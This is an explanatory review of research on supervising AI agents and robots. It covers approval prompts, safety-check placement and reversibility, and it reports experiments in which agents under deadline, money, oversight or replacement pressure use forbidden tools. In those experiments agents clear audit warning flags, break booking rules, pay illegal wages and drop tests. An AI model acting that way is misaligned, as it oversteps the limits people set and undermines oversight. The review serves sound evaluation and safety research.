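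Asking people for approval less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through 18 simulated actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. People who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven and spent 142 seconds in total. A second group saw only the 10 actions that a model had flagged, which included all seven. They blocked 53.9% and spent 120 seconds, so each skipped prompt saved less than 3 seconds on average.

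A third group first set rules for categories of actions, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions. Yan's sessions were short, so they don't show whether fewer prompts would help after hours of work, when approval fatigue is worse.

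Confirmation can also save time by catching errors before the agent builds on them. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise simulated agents with either one check at the end or several along the way. A program placed the checks to minimise the expected time for confirming, finding errors and redoing work. The extra checks cut the average task time from 265 seconds to 229. They reduced it by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early and 2% when it did so midway, but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

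Early checks were unusually valuable for these agents because the agents would have completed only about a third of tasks without correction. In a hypothetical task with 12 steps of 20 seconds each, catching an error halfway saves repeating the last six steps, or 120 seconds. If each step is right 91% of the time, the first half contains an error in 43% of runs, so a halfway check saves 52 seconds on average. If each step is right 99% of the time, the check saves only 7 seconds on average, less than the 10 seconds it takes.

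### Where to put the checks

Critics of added checks can point out that automatic checkers miss dangerous actions, people approve actions without reading them, and agents may skip their own checks when a deadline is near. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

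Defenders of checks reply that an imperfect check can still be worthwhile in the right place. Under the stopping rule, a check is worth more when a mistake would do more harm. Claude Code's auto mode applies this idea by skipping checks where mistakes matter least. The agent can read files and edit the project unchecked, because reading changes nothing and version control can undo the edits. Most other actions go through a fast filter, and only those it flags get a slower check that uses reasoning.

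The slower check reduced the share of harmless actions that auto mode blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, based on 52 real cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but misclassified the action as authorised by the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Engineers at the self-driving company Nuro built a similar system before auto mode existed. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, it approved the routine 90% of actions automatically and sent sensitive ones to a person.

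Whether an agent can safely ask for approval only before irreversible actions depends on which actions count as irreversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) applied different rules to recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of which contained malicious instructions, and counted how often the agent would have had to ask for approval under each rule.

| When the agent asks | Prompts in 1,209 harmless runs | Harmful actions covered |
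|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Before any change | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| Before actions it can't fully reverse, including possible data leaks | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |

Asking only before high-severity actions avoided 43% of the prompts but missed half the harmful actions that the "any change" rule covered. The third rule covered them all with only nine more prompts, because it treated visiting a webpage as a possible leak once the agent had read private data. Without that assumption, its coverage fell back to 18. So in these runs, defining "irreversible" narrowly lost much of the protection, while defining it broadly saved no prompts. The sample is small, and nobody answered the prompts, so the benefit would be lower if people approved without reading.

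Refusing irreversible actions can do more harm than asking. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) blocked any change that their system couldn't find a good enough way to undo. On airline tasks, this raised the average scores of the four weaker agents by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered those of the two strongest by 0.07 and 0.12. On retail tasks, five of the six agents did worse, one by 0.24. Customers often want changes that can't be undone, and a capable agent would usually have made the right one.

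An undo command doesn't always make a confirmation unnecessary. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file after someone else had edited it, the restoration erased that person's work every time. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. It didn't restore text in a rich-text editor in any of the three.

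## Experiments on deadlines and other pressure

A short time limit can stop an agent before it has tested its work. An agent that is only told to hurry could still run every check, but it may choose to skip some or break a rule to finish sooner. Time-limit experiments often combine both effects. No run reached the shorter limit in *OWE-Bench*, but the limit may still have lowered Claude Opus's score because the agent planned around it. To study the effect of instructions separately, researchers leave the agent's computation unchanged and vary what it reads about deadlines, losses or targets.

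### A safe tool that fails and a forbidden one that works

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 979 simulated scenarios involving cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, and AI systems that spread themselves. In each scenario, the agent has two tools that could finish the task. Its instructions forbid one and describe the harm it would do. In one scenario, the agent must complete a security audit, and the forbidden tool just clears the audit's warning flags.

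The safe tool always returns an error, described as a fault in the system's own server. The agent can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool. It first has up to 12 turns without pressure. Then it receives up to 12 messages urging it to finish, with up to 12 more turns after each. If it gives up, the next message arrives anyway. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or the messages run out.

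The messages grow more severe, and their senders change from automated systems to board members. The scale for deadlines has 11 levels, from no deadline to one already missed. The messages use only the nine levels in between, from more than six months left to less than an hour. The agent gets the same number of turns at every level, so a tighter deadline doesn't give it less time.

On average, the models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of runs before the first message and 46.9% by the end. When the researchers asked whether they were allowed to use the tool, the models correctly identified it as forbidden more than 99% of the time. Giving the tool a harmless-sounding name raised the final rate to 64.2%, even though the warnings stayed the same.

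### How much the deadline contributes

Each run used one of six kinds of pressure. The table shows how often agents had used the forbidden tool by the end.

| Kind of pressure | What the strongest messages describe | Forbidden tool used |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The organisation is close to bankruptcy | 49.0% |
| Weak oversight | Nobody is likely to detect a violation | 48.2% |
| Scarce resources | Almost no processing power is left | 48.2% |
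| Time | Less than an hour remains, and delay will cause severe losses | 46.4% |
| Self-preservation | The organisation is about to replace the agent | 45.3% |
| Power | Success will bring the agent near-total authority | 42.8% |

Time pressure was about as effective as the other kinds, but these figures don't isolate its effect, because messages of every kind included a deadline that tightened at the same rate. The time-pressure messages also described losses from delay. In the audit scenario, Gemini 2.0 Flash read that it had 96 hours left and that the chance of anyone detecting a violation had fallen to about 9%. It cited both figures before clearing the flags.

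A simpler possible cause of the rise from 18.6% to 46.9% is that agents had more chances to break the rule. The 18.6% covers one stage of up to 12 turns, while the 46.9% covers up to 13 such stages. An agent with a small, constant chance of using the tool at each stage would be more likely to use it at least once in a longer run, just as pass@k rises with the number of attempts. The last column below shows the rates expected if that chance were constant and the stages were independent.

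| Model | Before the first message | By the end | Predicted from repetition alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | over 99% |

Of the 12 models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash exceeded the prediction, so the totals can't prove that pressure had an effect. They don't rule one out either, because the stages aren't independent, since some scenarios tempt a model much more than others.

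The timing of the violations is better evidence. GPT-4o used the forbidden tool 2.6 times as often in the stage after the first message as in the stage before it, and Gemini 2.0 Flash 7.4 times as often. The message therefore probably increased violations, but not because the deadline was close, since it was still more than six months away. Across all models, the first message accounted for an average of 23% of forbidden-tool use. The last two messages, sent with less than an hour left, accounted for under 4%, although by then the agents most prone to using the tool had already done so.

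The agents may have been responding to another request to finish a task they had repeatedly failed to complete. The scenarios already include neutral messages, and sending those in place of the pressure messages would show how much a reminder affects the agents without a deadline or a threat.

### When urgency conflicts with a rule

In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) adapted 1,000 tasks from three existing benchmarks and a set of medical cases, and gave each task low-pressure and high-pressure versions. They created pressure by combining urgent language with a goal that conflicted with a rule. In some tasks, no plan could satisfy both the goal and the rule, and the right response was to refuse and explain why.

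For example, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without booking a flight. It found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late. When the request stressed urgency, the agent decided to book a flight "as an exception". When the request had the same goal, rule and trains but no urgent language, the agent refused. This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of an instruction to hurry, but it is a single example, which the researchers chose as an illustration.

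Their main results cover many more tasks. At each step, a checker counted how many applicable rules the agent had broken. The table gives the average share of checks that agents failed. The last column shows the effect of "pressure isolation", in which one model call removes the urgent language and raw error messages, and a second call plans from the resulting summary.

| Model | Low pressure | High pressure | High pressure with isolation |
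|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 45.5% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.8% | 53.2% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.2% | 67.2% | 64.6% |

High pressure raised the failure rates of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o by 13 to 22 percentage points. Isolation removed about 40% of the increase for Gemini, 20% for Qwen and 10% for GPT-4o.

Jiang and Tang conclude that the violations came from how the agents perceived the pressure rather than from the difficulty of the tasks. The results support this only weakly, because most of the increase remained after isolation. The conflict between the goal and the rule also remained, and the deadline may have too, since the planner needed to know the goal. Isolation removed error messages as well as urgency, so the lack of urgency may not explain even Gemini's improvement.

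Extra deliberation didn't help either. When GPT-4o had to criticise its own plan before acting, it failed 47.1% of checks under high pressure, slightly more than without the criticism. This suggests that the agent broke rules for some reason other than a lack of time to notice them. Separately comparing the plan with the rules improved results by only 3.2% in preliminary tests, in line with the weak results for checks described earlier.

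### How agents justified breaking rules

The agents' written reasoning often mentioned the pressure. Jiang and Tang had GPT-4o score this reasoning from 0 to 5. Refusing on principle scored 0, forgetting the rule scored 2, and arguing that the stakes justified breaking it scored 5. GPT-4o averaged 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.4, compared with 1.6 for the small model Qwen3-8B. The researchers infer that weaker models tend to lose track of rules, while stronger ones justify breaking them.

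GPT-4o's scores matched the majority judgment of three human reviewers on 92% of 300 samples, so the scoring seems sound. The inference is less certain, because it rests on five models and an agent's explanation may not reveal what caused its action. The claim that agents trade safety for success also fits only some models. Under pressure, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 60.9% to 69.0%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro broke more rules and its success rate fell from 66.3% to 58.5%.

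In *PropensityBench*, agents most often justified using the forbidden tool by saying that the task required it. Many also cited the pressure itself, and others argued that the benefits outweighed the risks. The first justification was factually correct, since the safe tool never worked, but the agents were wrong to treat finishing the task as more important than obeying the rule.

### Pressure without a deadline

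In a preliminary test, Jiang and Tang made travel-planning tasks longer than 50 steps or added random tool errors. Both changes led agents to break more rules, even though the tasks contained no urgent language.

Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, tested eight models in simulated economies, where agents managed investments, set wages and priced services. In about a third of the 828 cases, the agent had a performance goal and nobody asked it to do anything wrong. Depending on the model, between 10.1% and 29.5% of actions in these cases still broke a rule. The models committed some violations that they refused to commit when asked. When a user asked an agent to exceed the legal limit on a risky investment, no model did. When given only a target for returns, two models exceeded the limit in more than 90% of their actions.

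A second test followed agents over 30 periods. The researchers raised the performance target every ten periods for one group, left it fixed for the other, and kept everything else the same. In the investment task, agents with a fixed target never broke the limit. Those with rising targets obeyed it for the first ten periods, then broke it in 87.5% of decisions over the next ten.

In the wage task, agents obeyed the law until the final ten periods, when the target for labour costs fell to 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320. Five of the eight models then paid illegal wages. Violations in both tasks began only when the agent couldn't reach the target lawfully, so the harder target removed the lawful way to succeed as well as adding pressure. Deadlines may likewise do little harm until they leave too little time for the safe method, at which point the agent must either break a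 rule or fail.

The agents in these studies broke explicit rules, but a hurried user may only want less testing. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) had agents build other AI agents for a simulated business customer. In one version, the customer was difficult and applied several scripted kinds of pressure. For example, the customer mentioned testing, then dismissed it by saying they would trust the system if it ran. A good response was to keep the tests and explain the risk of skipping them. The agents did this in none of six cases.

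With only six cases, the true share of agents that would protect the tests could still be as high as about 45%. The researchers ran each of the seven tasks only once with the difficult customer, which gave 24 usable results across all kinds of pressure. Agents did better when the customer objected to a design choice without giving a reason, holding firm in five of seven cases. The script also included an impatient customer who interrupts a careful plan and demands fewer steps. However, all 24 results came from four other kinds of pressure, so the test doesn't show how agents respond to impatience.

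### Artificial scenarios and older models

These experiments probably exaggerate how often agents break rules in ordinary work, because tasks seldom block every safe method while leaving a forbidden one available. Language models wrote the scenarios in *PropensityBench*, and 54 reviewers checked them for realism, but a tool with a prominent warning beside another that never works still looks like a test. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use, or it may use the forbidden tool because it assumes that nothing real will happen.

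Jiang and Tang argue that their results are a lower bound, because real deployments add legal and emotional pressure that a simulation can't reproduce. But an agent that believed the harm was real might be more careful, so the results could be too low or too high.

Another limitation is that Sehwag and colleagues and Jiang and Tang tested models from 2024 and 2025, so their exact rates may not apply to current ones. Greater ability doesn't seem to solve the problem by itself. Across the 12 models in *PropensityBench*, general ability was almost unrelated to use of the forbidden tool. Of the eight models that Ling and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 broke the fewest rules on single decisions, but both broke the investment limit at least 90% of the time after the target rose. Training may matter more, particularly if it rewards agents for finishing quickly.

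### A cleaner experiment

To find out whether telling agents to hurry makes them less safe, researchers could run the same tasks in four groups, with ample time or less time and with or without the instruction. Comparing the two groups with ample time would show the effect of the instruction, and comparing the two groups without the instruction would show the effect of having less time.

Every group would need the same model, reasoning effort, tools, permissions and consequences of failure. Agents without the instruction would receive a neutral message, such as a request to continue the audit, with the same length, sender and timing. The safe tool would need to work in some tasks, and some deadlines would need to leave enough time to use it. Otherwise, the experiment would measure only what agents do when they can't succeed safely.

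An agent told to hurry may also reason less, even when it is allowed to reason for just as long. Researchers would need to record how much it reasoned and which checks it ran. They could also run a version of the experiment that requires the same amount of reasoning from every agent, which would show whether the instruction changes decisions in some other way.

Researchers would need to score skipped checks and forbidden actions separately. Under the stopping rule, a real deadline makes each minute more valuable, so an agent may be right to skip a check that is unlikely to find anything, but the deadline doesn't justify clearing the warning flags on a security audit. If agents took forbidden actions in 10% of runs without the instruction and 15% with it, researchers would need about 700 independent runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

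## Robots: slow decisions and fast movement

A robot's surroundings keep changing while it decides what to do, unlike the files and screens that most of the agents described so far work on. If a robot photographs a clear path and then takes five seconds to decide how to move, someone walking at a normal pace will have covered about seven metres. A robot that decides slowly therefore acts on an outdated view, and it also spends longer standing in people's way.

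Fast movement is also dangerous, because a robot that moves twice as fast has half as long to notice and correct an error and, with the same braking, needs four times the distance to stop. A faster robot may therefore be safer or more dangerous, depending on whether it decides or moves faster.

### The same streets, paused and running

*RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of slow decisions in a simulated city. The agent delivers a package along one of 36 routes, past pedestrians, vehicles, loose objects, and patches of oil and water. At each step, a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text) receives a camera view and the direction of the next waypoint, then picks one of 16 actions. The agent can move 1, 2 or 4 metres, turn, or wait for up to three seconds.

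Eight models ran every route twice in the most crowded setting, once in a static evaluation, where the simulator paused while the model computed its next action, and once in a real-time evaluation, where it kept running. A run counted as safe only if the agent arrived without a collision, a traffic violation or contact with a hazard.

| Average per run | World paused | World running |
|---|---|---|
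| Success rate | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Safe success rate | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions while thinking | 0 | 34.3 |
| Collisions while acting | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| Decisions | 46.4 | 59.7 |

Agents had 12.3 times as many collisions when the world kept running as when it paused, and only 2 of the 288 runs were safe, compared with 57 when it paused. The success rate still rose slightly, because an agent could bump into dozens of pedestrians and succeed. Every failed run in both modes ended with a vehicle hitting the agent, which happened 25 times with the world paused and 17 times with it running.

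Four runs in five were unsafe even when the world paused, so slow thinking wasn't the only problem. But the paused test was a poor guide to which model was safest when the world kept running. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, had the fewest collisions in the paused world (1.2 per run) but 36.6 in the running one. Grok 4.6 went from third best to worst, with 78.4. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked fifth in the paused world but had the fewest collisions in the running one, at 18.9.

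### Standing in the way

About 84% of the collisions in the running world happened while the agent was thinking. In one run, while the agent was deciding what to do, a pedestrian collided with it. At the next step, the model took 5.8 seconds to decide to wait one second for a pedestrian to pass.

Multiplying the number of decisions by the average response time gives a rough total for thinking time. Fable's total was about 5 minutes per run, and Grok's was 43. All eight models had between 1.5 and 3 collisions per minute of thinking time. Xu and colleagues found that total thinking time explained 93% of the variation in collisions across models, while response time alone explained 78%. These percentages are imprecise because they are based on only eight models.

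Most of the added danger came from standing in a crowd while deciding, rather than from acting on an outdated view. Collisions while the agent was acting nearly doubled, but the agents also made more decisions, so the rate per decision rose by about half. A robot that moved to a quiet spot before thinking might avoid many of the collisions that happen while it stands still, without deciding any faster.

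### More reasoning, more collisions

Raising reasoning effort from each model's default to its highest tested setting increased collisions from 40.7 to 62.0 per run. The success rate hardly changed, from 94.1% to 94.8%, and none of the 288 runs was safe. The extra thought may have improved the actions slightly, since collisions while acting fell from 6.4 to 5.9, but collisions while thinking rose from 34.3 to 56.1.

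The table shows collisions per run for six of the models, with the average response time in brackets.

| Model | Lowest effort | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25.3 (2.8 s) | 18.9 (5.8 s) | 64.9 (51.9 s) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 38.2 (3.5 s) | 20.9 (5.2 s) | 46.6 (24.2 s) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.8 (10.2 s) | 28.2 (9.3 s) | 31.5 (13.0 s) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.0 (6.4 s) | 29.8 (7.7 s) | 51.8 (14.6 s) |
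| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.6 (5.4 s) | 33.0 (12.6 s) | 81.2 (36.7 s) |
| Grok 4.6 | 37.8 (10.4 s) | 78.4 (38.2 s) | 90.1 (53.1 s) |

Each of the eight models had its fewest collisions at an effort setting below the highest. At the highest setting, Fable took nine times as long per decision as at its middle setting, but moved only 11% further along the route per decision.

Too little thinking also hurt some models. On the lowest effort setting, Fable needed 114 decisions per run instead of 56 because it spent more than half of them turning or waiting, and its total thinking time stayed about the same. Sonnet had 24 collisions per run on the lowest setting, compared with 9 on the middle one. Fable, Sonnet and Sol did best on the middle setting, and the other five models did best on the lowest.

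This fits the stopping rule, but delay does unusual harm here. A minute of thinking on these streets delays the delivery and also brings one and a half to three more collisions. So the agent should stop thinking much sooner than it would in desk work, even though the stakes are higher.

### Fewer and longer moves

A slow model can partly compensate by deciding less often. Averaged over three levels of crowding, Inkling took 26 seconds per decision and Astra took 6.6, yet both had about 22 collisions per run. Inkling made 4-metre moves 41% of the time, compared with 24.5% for Astra, and finished in 38.5 decisions, compared with Astra's 51.7. Grok was slower than Inkling and tended to make short moves. It needed 61 decisions and had nearly 60 collisions.

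A longer move makes the robot rely on one view for only slightly longer. At 2 metres per second, a 4-metre move takes two seconds. Splitting it into two 2-metre moves gives the robot a fresh view after one second but adds a decision, which took 19 seconds on average in the running world. For most of these models, shorter moves therefore add far more exposure than they remove.

The agents nevertheless chose shorter moves when the world was running, and the share of 4-metre moves fell from 32.7% to 15.2%. The instructions may have caused this, because the real-time version warned that "longer movement increases uncertainty" and the static version didn't. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the running clock with that of the different advice. The advice may also have backfired, because shorter moves require more decisions.

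### Training an agent to act under delay

Xu and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, to choose better actions when every decision takes three seconds. A planning program with access to the simulator's hidden data, such as each pedestrian's speed, first produced 105 example runs. The researchers trained one version to imitate the planner and others with offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from recorded runs which actions lead to high rewards. Rewards were higher for progress and arrival, and lower for collisions, violations and time taken.

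| Version | Success rate | Collisions per 100 m | Progress per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.0% | 17.8 | 0.62 m |
| Imitation | 87.5% | 6.7 | 2.08 m |
| Reinforcement learning, planner's runs | 78.1% | 3.7 | 3.25 m |
| Reinforcement learning, planner's and own runs | 87.5% | 2.0 | 2.94 m |

The best version learned from the planner's runs and 120 of the model's own runs, including some that failed. It had about a ninth as many collisions per 100 metres as the untrained model and less than a third as many as the imitator. The delay was the same for all of them, so the gain came from better actions, including ones that covered more ground and so left the agent standing still less often.

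Imitation also produced a robot that was too cautious. At crossings with signals, the imitating model rated waiting only slightly higher than walking. When it always took the top-rated action, it sometimes waited forever and succeeded only 34.4% of the time. Choosing actions at random, in proportion to their ratings, raised the success rate to 87.5%.

The result comes from only 32 runs per version, on the least crowded streets. Even the best version averaged 1.6 collisions per run.

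### Why the collision counts are too high

A robot on a real street would probably have far fewer than 40 collisions per delivery. The simulator can count one long contact several times, so 40 collisions may involve fewer than 40 people. Its pedestrians also follow scripts, whereas many real people would walk around a stationary robot.

The definition of a safe run is also strict. Touching a patch of water makes a run unsafe, even though the water doesn't affect the robot's movement. The agents touched 1.8 hazards per run on average, so few runs would have been safe even without collisions. The number of collisions is therefore a better measure of delay's effect than the 0.7% safe success rate.

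The biggest omission from Xu and colleagues' benchmark is a fast reflex controller. Many designs pair a slow model with a simpler program that reacts to obstacles at once. Xu and colleagues cite one such system, AsyncVLA, which steers continuously on the robot while a larger model works with a delay. Their benchmark instead measures what happens when a large model makes every decision alone. To prevent most of the collisions, however, a reflex controller would have had to move the robot aside rather than just brake, because the robot was already standing still.

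### Losing precision at speed

Moving faster can make a robot fail even when nothing around it changes. Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?*, tested this with a simulated humanoid that picks up a small parcel, turns it and slides it into a slot with 10 mm to spare on each side. They kept the pick-up at normal speed and sped up everything after it.

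The study compared a scripted expert, which follows a fixed path, with a policy trained on 297 of the expert's successful runs at speeds from half to twice normal. Each success rate in the table comes from 100 runs. The last two columns give the average time per success, including time spent on failed runs.

| Speed after pick-up | Length of run | Expert | Learner | Time per success, expert | Time per success, learner |
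|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 14.1 s | 100% | 100% | 14.1 s | 14.1 s |
| 1.5 times | 11.5 s | 99% | 91% | 11.6 s | 12.6 s |
| 2 times | 10.2 s | 84% | 53% | 12.1 s | 19.2 s |
| 2.5 times | 9.4 s | 29% | 0% | 32.5 s | – |

Of these four speeds, 1.5 times normal gives the highest throughput for both the expert and the learner. At double speed, the learner takes longer per success than at normal speed because nearly half its runs fail. High speed is even less attractive when failures need fixing. Going from 1.5 times to double speed saves the expert 1.3 seconds per run but adds 15 failures per 100 runs, so it is worthwhile only if a failure takes less than about 9 seconds to fix. For the learner, a fix must take less than about 3 seconds.

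The expert lost accuracy at higher speeds. The arm's motors weren't the cause, since its joints stayed below a fifth of their maximum speed. Just before insertion, the parcel's angle was typically off by 2.2° at normal speed and 10.3° at 2.5 times normal speed, and the task allowed a final error of less than 10°. The parcel also pressed harder against the slot at the higher speed. Of the learner's 47 failures at double speed, 35 were also misalignments.

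Testing only at normal speed would have shown no difference between the expert and the learner. It would also have missed that the learner got worse when it slowed down, succeeding in 84% of runs at half speed, while the expert still succeeded every time. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 50 to 297 raised the learner's success rate from 27% to 100% at normal speed, but only from 46% to 53% at double speed, an increase that could be due to chance.

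Some of the failures began with the grip. When Enwerem and colleagues had the learner pick up the parcel at normal speed, then moved its hand along the expert's path at double speed, 64% of runs succeeded, compared with 95% when the expert did the pick-up. Across all the policies they tested, 414 pick-ups left the parcel in a grip that couldn't resist a push from at least one direction, and all of those runs failed. A robot that checked its grip before moving the parcel could abandon such attempts early.

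These results come from one task in a simulator. Two more copies of the learner, which differed only in their random starting values, succeeded in 70% and 62% of runs at normal speed, and in 36% and 14% at double speed. The drop at double speed therefore seems real, but its size depends partly on those starting values.

### Speeding up only the easy parts

Robots trained on recordings of people steering them remotely often move slowly. The operators move cautiously to avoid mistakes, and the trained policy copies their pace. *VOLT* (Ramirez Sanchez, Evans and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways to speed up such policies on a real arm.

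One way to speed up a robot is to skip some of the actions its policy produces. In a cup-pushing task, this could make the robot skip lining up its gripper behind the cup. The scene also changed more between camera images than it had in training, so the policy received views it hadn't learned to handle.

Another way to make a robot move faster is to remove frames from the demonstrations before training, so that the policy learns faster movements. Keeping only every fourth frame throughout sharply reduced the success rate. The robot missed the cup or knocked it, and by the time it reacted, the gripper had moved too far away to recover.

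VOLT removes frames from demonstrations only where moving faster is unlikely to matter. A vision-language model labels each stretch of a demonstration as one to speed up or leave alone. The robot can then move quickly across an empty table and slow down to grasp a cup. On a plug-insertion task, training a policy with VOLT instead of on the original recordings raised its success rate from 53% to 63% and cut its time from 46 seconds to 19. The researchers suggest that success rose because a shorter task needs fewer decisions, so small errors have fewer chances to build up.

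Deciding which parts are easy requires some understanding of the task. In one test, the arm carried a tower of loose blocks in a straight line. A method that measures difficulty by the complexity of the path sped up the whole movement, and the tower fell apart. VOLT kept the original speed because it accounted for the risk that the blocks would fall.

Even the easy parts of a task can be done too fast. When Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues sped these parts up until the arm could no longer follow its commands accurately, the success rate fell by about 30% on both tasks they tried. The robot hardly finished any sooner, because it had to repeat or correct its movements.

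High speed also makes the robot's view go out of date sooner. These policies plan about 0.8 seconds of movement at a time. At four times the demonstrated speed, the robot moves as far in that time as the human did in 3.2 seconds. A faster robot therefore needs to look and plan more often, but quick planning is difficult for a large model.

### Choosing a speed for each movement

In VOLT, the user chooses how much to speed up the easy parts. *RePace* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to choose a speed-up factor of 1, 1.5 or 2 for each short stretch of a demonstration. A program first works out which camera views and commands each factor would remove from the training data. The language model then picks a factor by comparing that loss with the time saved. For example, it may choose a lower factor where the gripper shifts sideways to line up with a cup.

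They tested the method on a real robot arm with 32 trials per task. The table gives the success rate and the average time of successful trials.

| Task | Original pace | Uniform, 1.5 times | VOLT | RePace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cups | 71.9%, 41.6 s | 62.5%, 26.8 s | 59.4%, 31.4 s | 68.8%, 21.4 s |
| Middle cup to basket | 81.3%, 26.8 s | 68.8%, 17.2 s | 62.5%, 20.7 s | 75.0%, 14.3 s |
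| Chicken to plate | 62.5%, 23.8 s | 59.4%, 17.7 s | 53.1%, 20.3 s | 59.4%, 14.8 s |

RePace nearly halved the time for stacking cups and succeeded in 22 of 32 trials, compared with 23 for the original policy. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, RePace saves time overall unless a failure takes more than about 11 minutes to fix. But 32 trials are too few to measure such a small difference in success rate. The true change could be anything from a loss of about 25 percentage points to a gain of 19, and with a 25-point loss, RePace would save time only if a failure took less than about 80 seconds to fix. Over all three tasks, the original policy succeeded in 69 of 96 trials and RePace in 65.

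In Lee and colleagues' tests, VOLT succeeded less often and took longer than uniform speed-up on every task. They had to adapt VOLT to a different type of policy, which may have hurt its performance, and each team found that its own method worked best. Still, the results suggest that speeding up selected parts can work worse than speeding up everything if the parts are poorly chosen.

The best evidence for selective speed-up comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, where each method had 2,000 trials. Successful runs averaged 94 steps with uniform doubling and 96 with RePace, but RePace succeeded in 92.5% of trials, compared with 84.6% for uniform doubling. The original policy averaged 151 steps and succeeded in 97.5% of trials.

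Times for successful runs alone also overstate the benefit. Lee and colleagues therefore calculated the number of steps per success, counting each failed run as using all the time allowed. By that measure, RePace was 1.26 times as fast as the original on LIBERO, compared with 1.57 times for successful runs alone. On a set of simulated kitchen tasks, it was only 1.5% faster, and on the pick-and-place tasks in that set it was slower. They didn't report this measure for the real arm.

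### Hesitation and difficulty

Moon and colleagues, whose comparison of robots at matched speeds was described earlier, question whether the slow parts of a demonstration are the hard ones. They trained a model on recordings of people moving a gripper by hand, which is faster than steering a robot arm remotely. The model takes the path of a remote demonstration and predicts how fast a person holding the gripper would have moved along it.

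The median predicted speed-up was 1.57 times near grasps and releases and 1.28 times between them. Remote operators seem to hesitate around objects more than the task requires. VOLT would label many of those moments delicate and leave the hesitation in.

On a real arm, this method cut the time to stack three cups from 6.02 to 3.50 seconds, and each version succeeded in 29 of 30 trials. Stacking cups requires less precision than inserting a parcel into a narrow slot, so the two findings don't conflict. How much a robot should slow down near an object depends on how accurately it must place the object.

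A policy trained only on the fastest demonstrations, the shortest quarter of the cup recordings, succeeded in just 9 of 30 trials. The successful policy learned from all the recordings, with their timing adjusted.

The controller, the program that turns a policy's output into motor commands, also affected the success rate. A standard controller sends the arm one target position after another without planning for the arm's limits, so the arm may lag behind or trigger a safety stop. The controller that Moon and colleagues built plans a smooth path and slows down only where the arm would otherwise exceed a limit. With the original towel-folding policy, the standard controller succeeded in 4 of 30 trials and the new one in 29. Some failures that seem to result from speed may therefore result from a poor controller.

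A robot can also choose its speed as it works. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) drafts the next movement at several speeds, and one version picks the fastest draft that keeps hand and finger movement per step within set limits. Other systems, such as SpeedTuning and π*0.6, learn from the robot's own attempts.

### Speed limits near people

Safety standards limit how fast a robot may move when someone is near, because factories can't rely on its success rate to protect the people around it. The main standard for industrial robot installations is ISO 10218-2, last updated in February 2025. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* lists speed limits and minimum separation distances among its subjects. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, says the 2025 edition absorbed an earlier specification for robots that share a workspace with people. It covers three ways of working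 together: a person can guide the robot by hand, the robot can slow down or stop as people approach, or it can limit the force of any contact.

The second method, speed and separation monitoring, depends on how far a person can travel before the robot stops. Drives and Controls' *Safety standard EN ISO 13855* gives the general formula from the 2024 edition of that standard, which covers the positioning of safety devices around machines:

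*S* = (*K* × *T*) + *D*DS + *Z*

*S* is the minimum distance between the person and the danger, and it can't be less than 100 mm. *K* is the speed at which the person approaches, and *T* is the time from detecting them until the machine stops. *D*DS allows for how far someone can reach past the sensor before it detects them, and *Z* is an extra margin for things like measurement errors.

Suppose someone walks towards a robot arm at 1,600 mm per second. The sensor and control system take 0.2 seconds to react, and the arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop from full speed, so *T* is 0.5 seconds. If the allowances are 850 mm for reaching and 100 mm for errors, then

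*S* = 1,600 × 0.5 + 850 + 100 = 1,750 mm.

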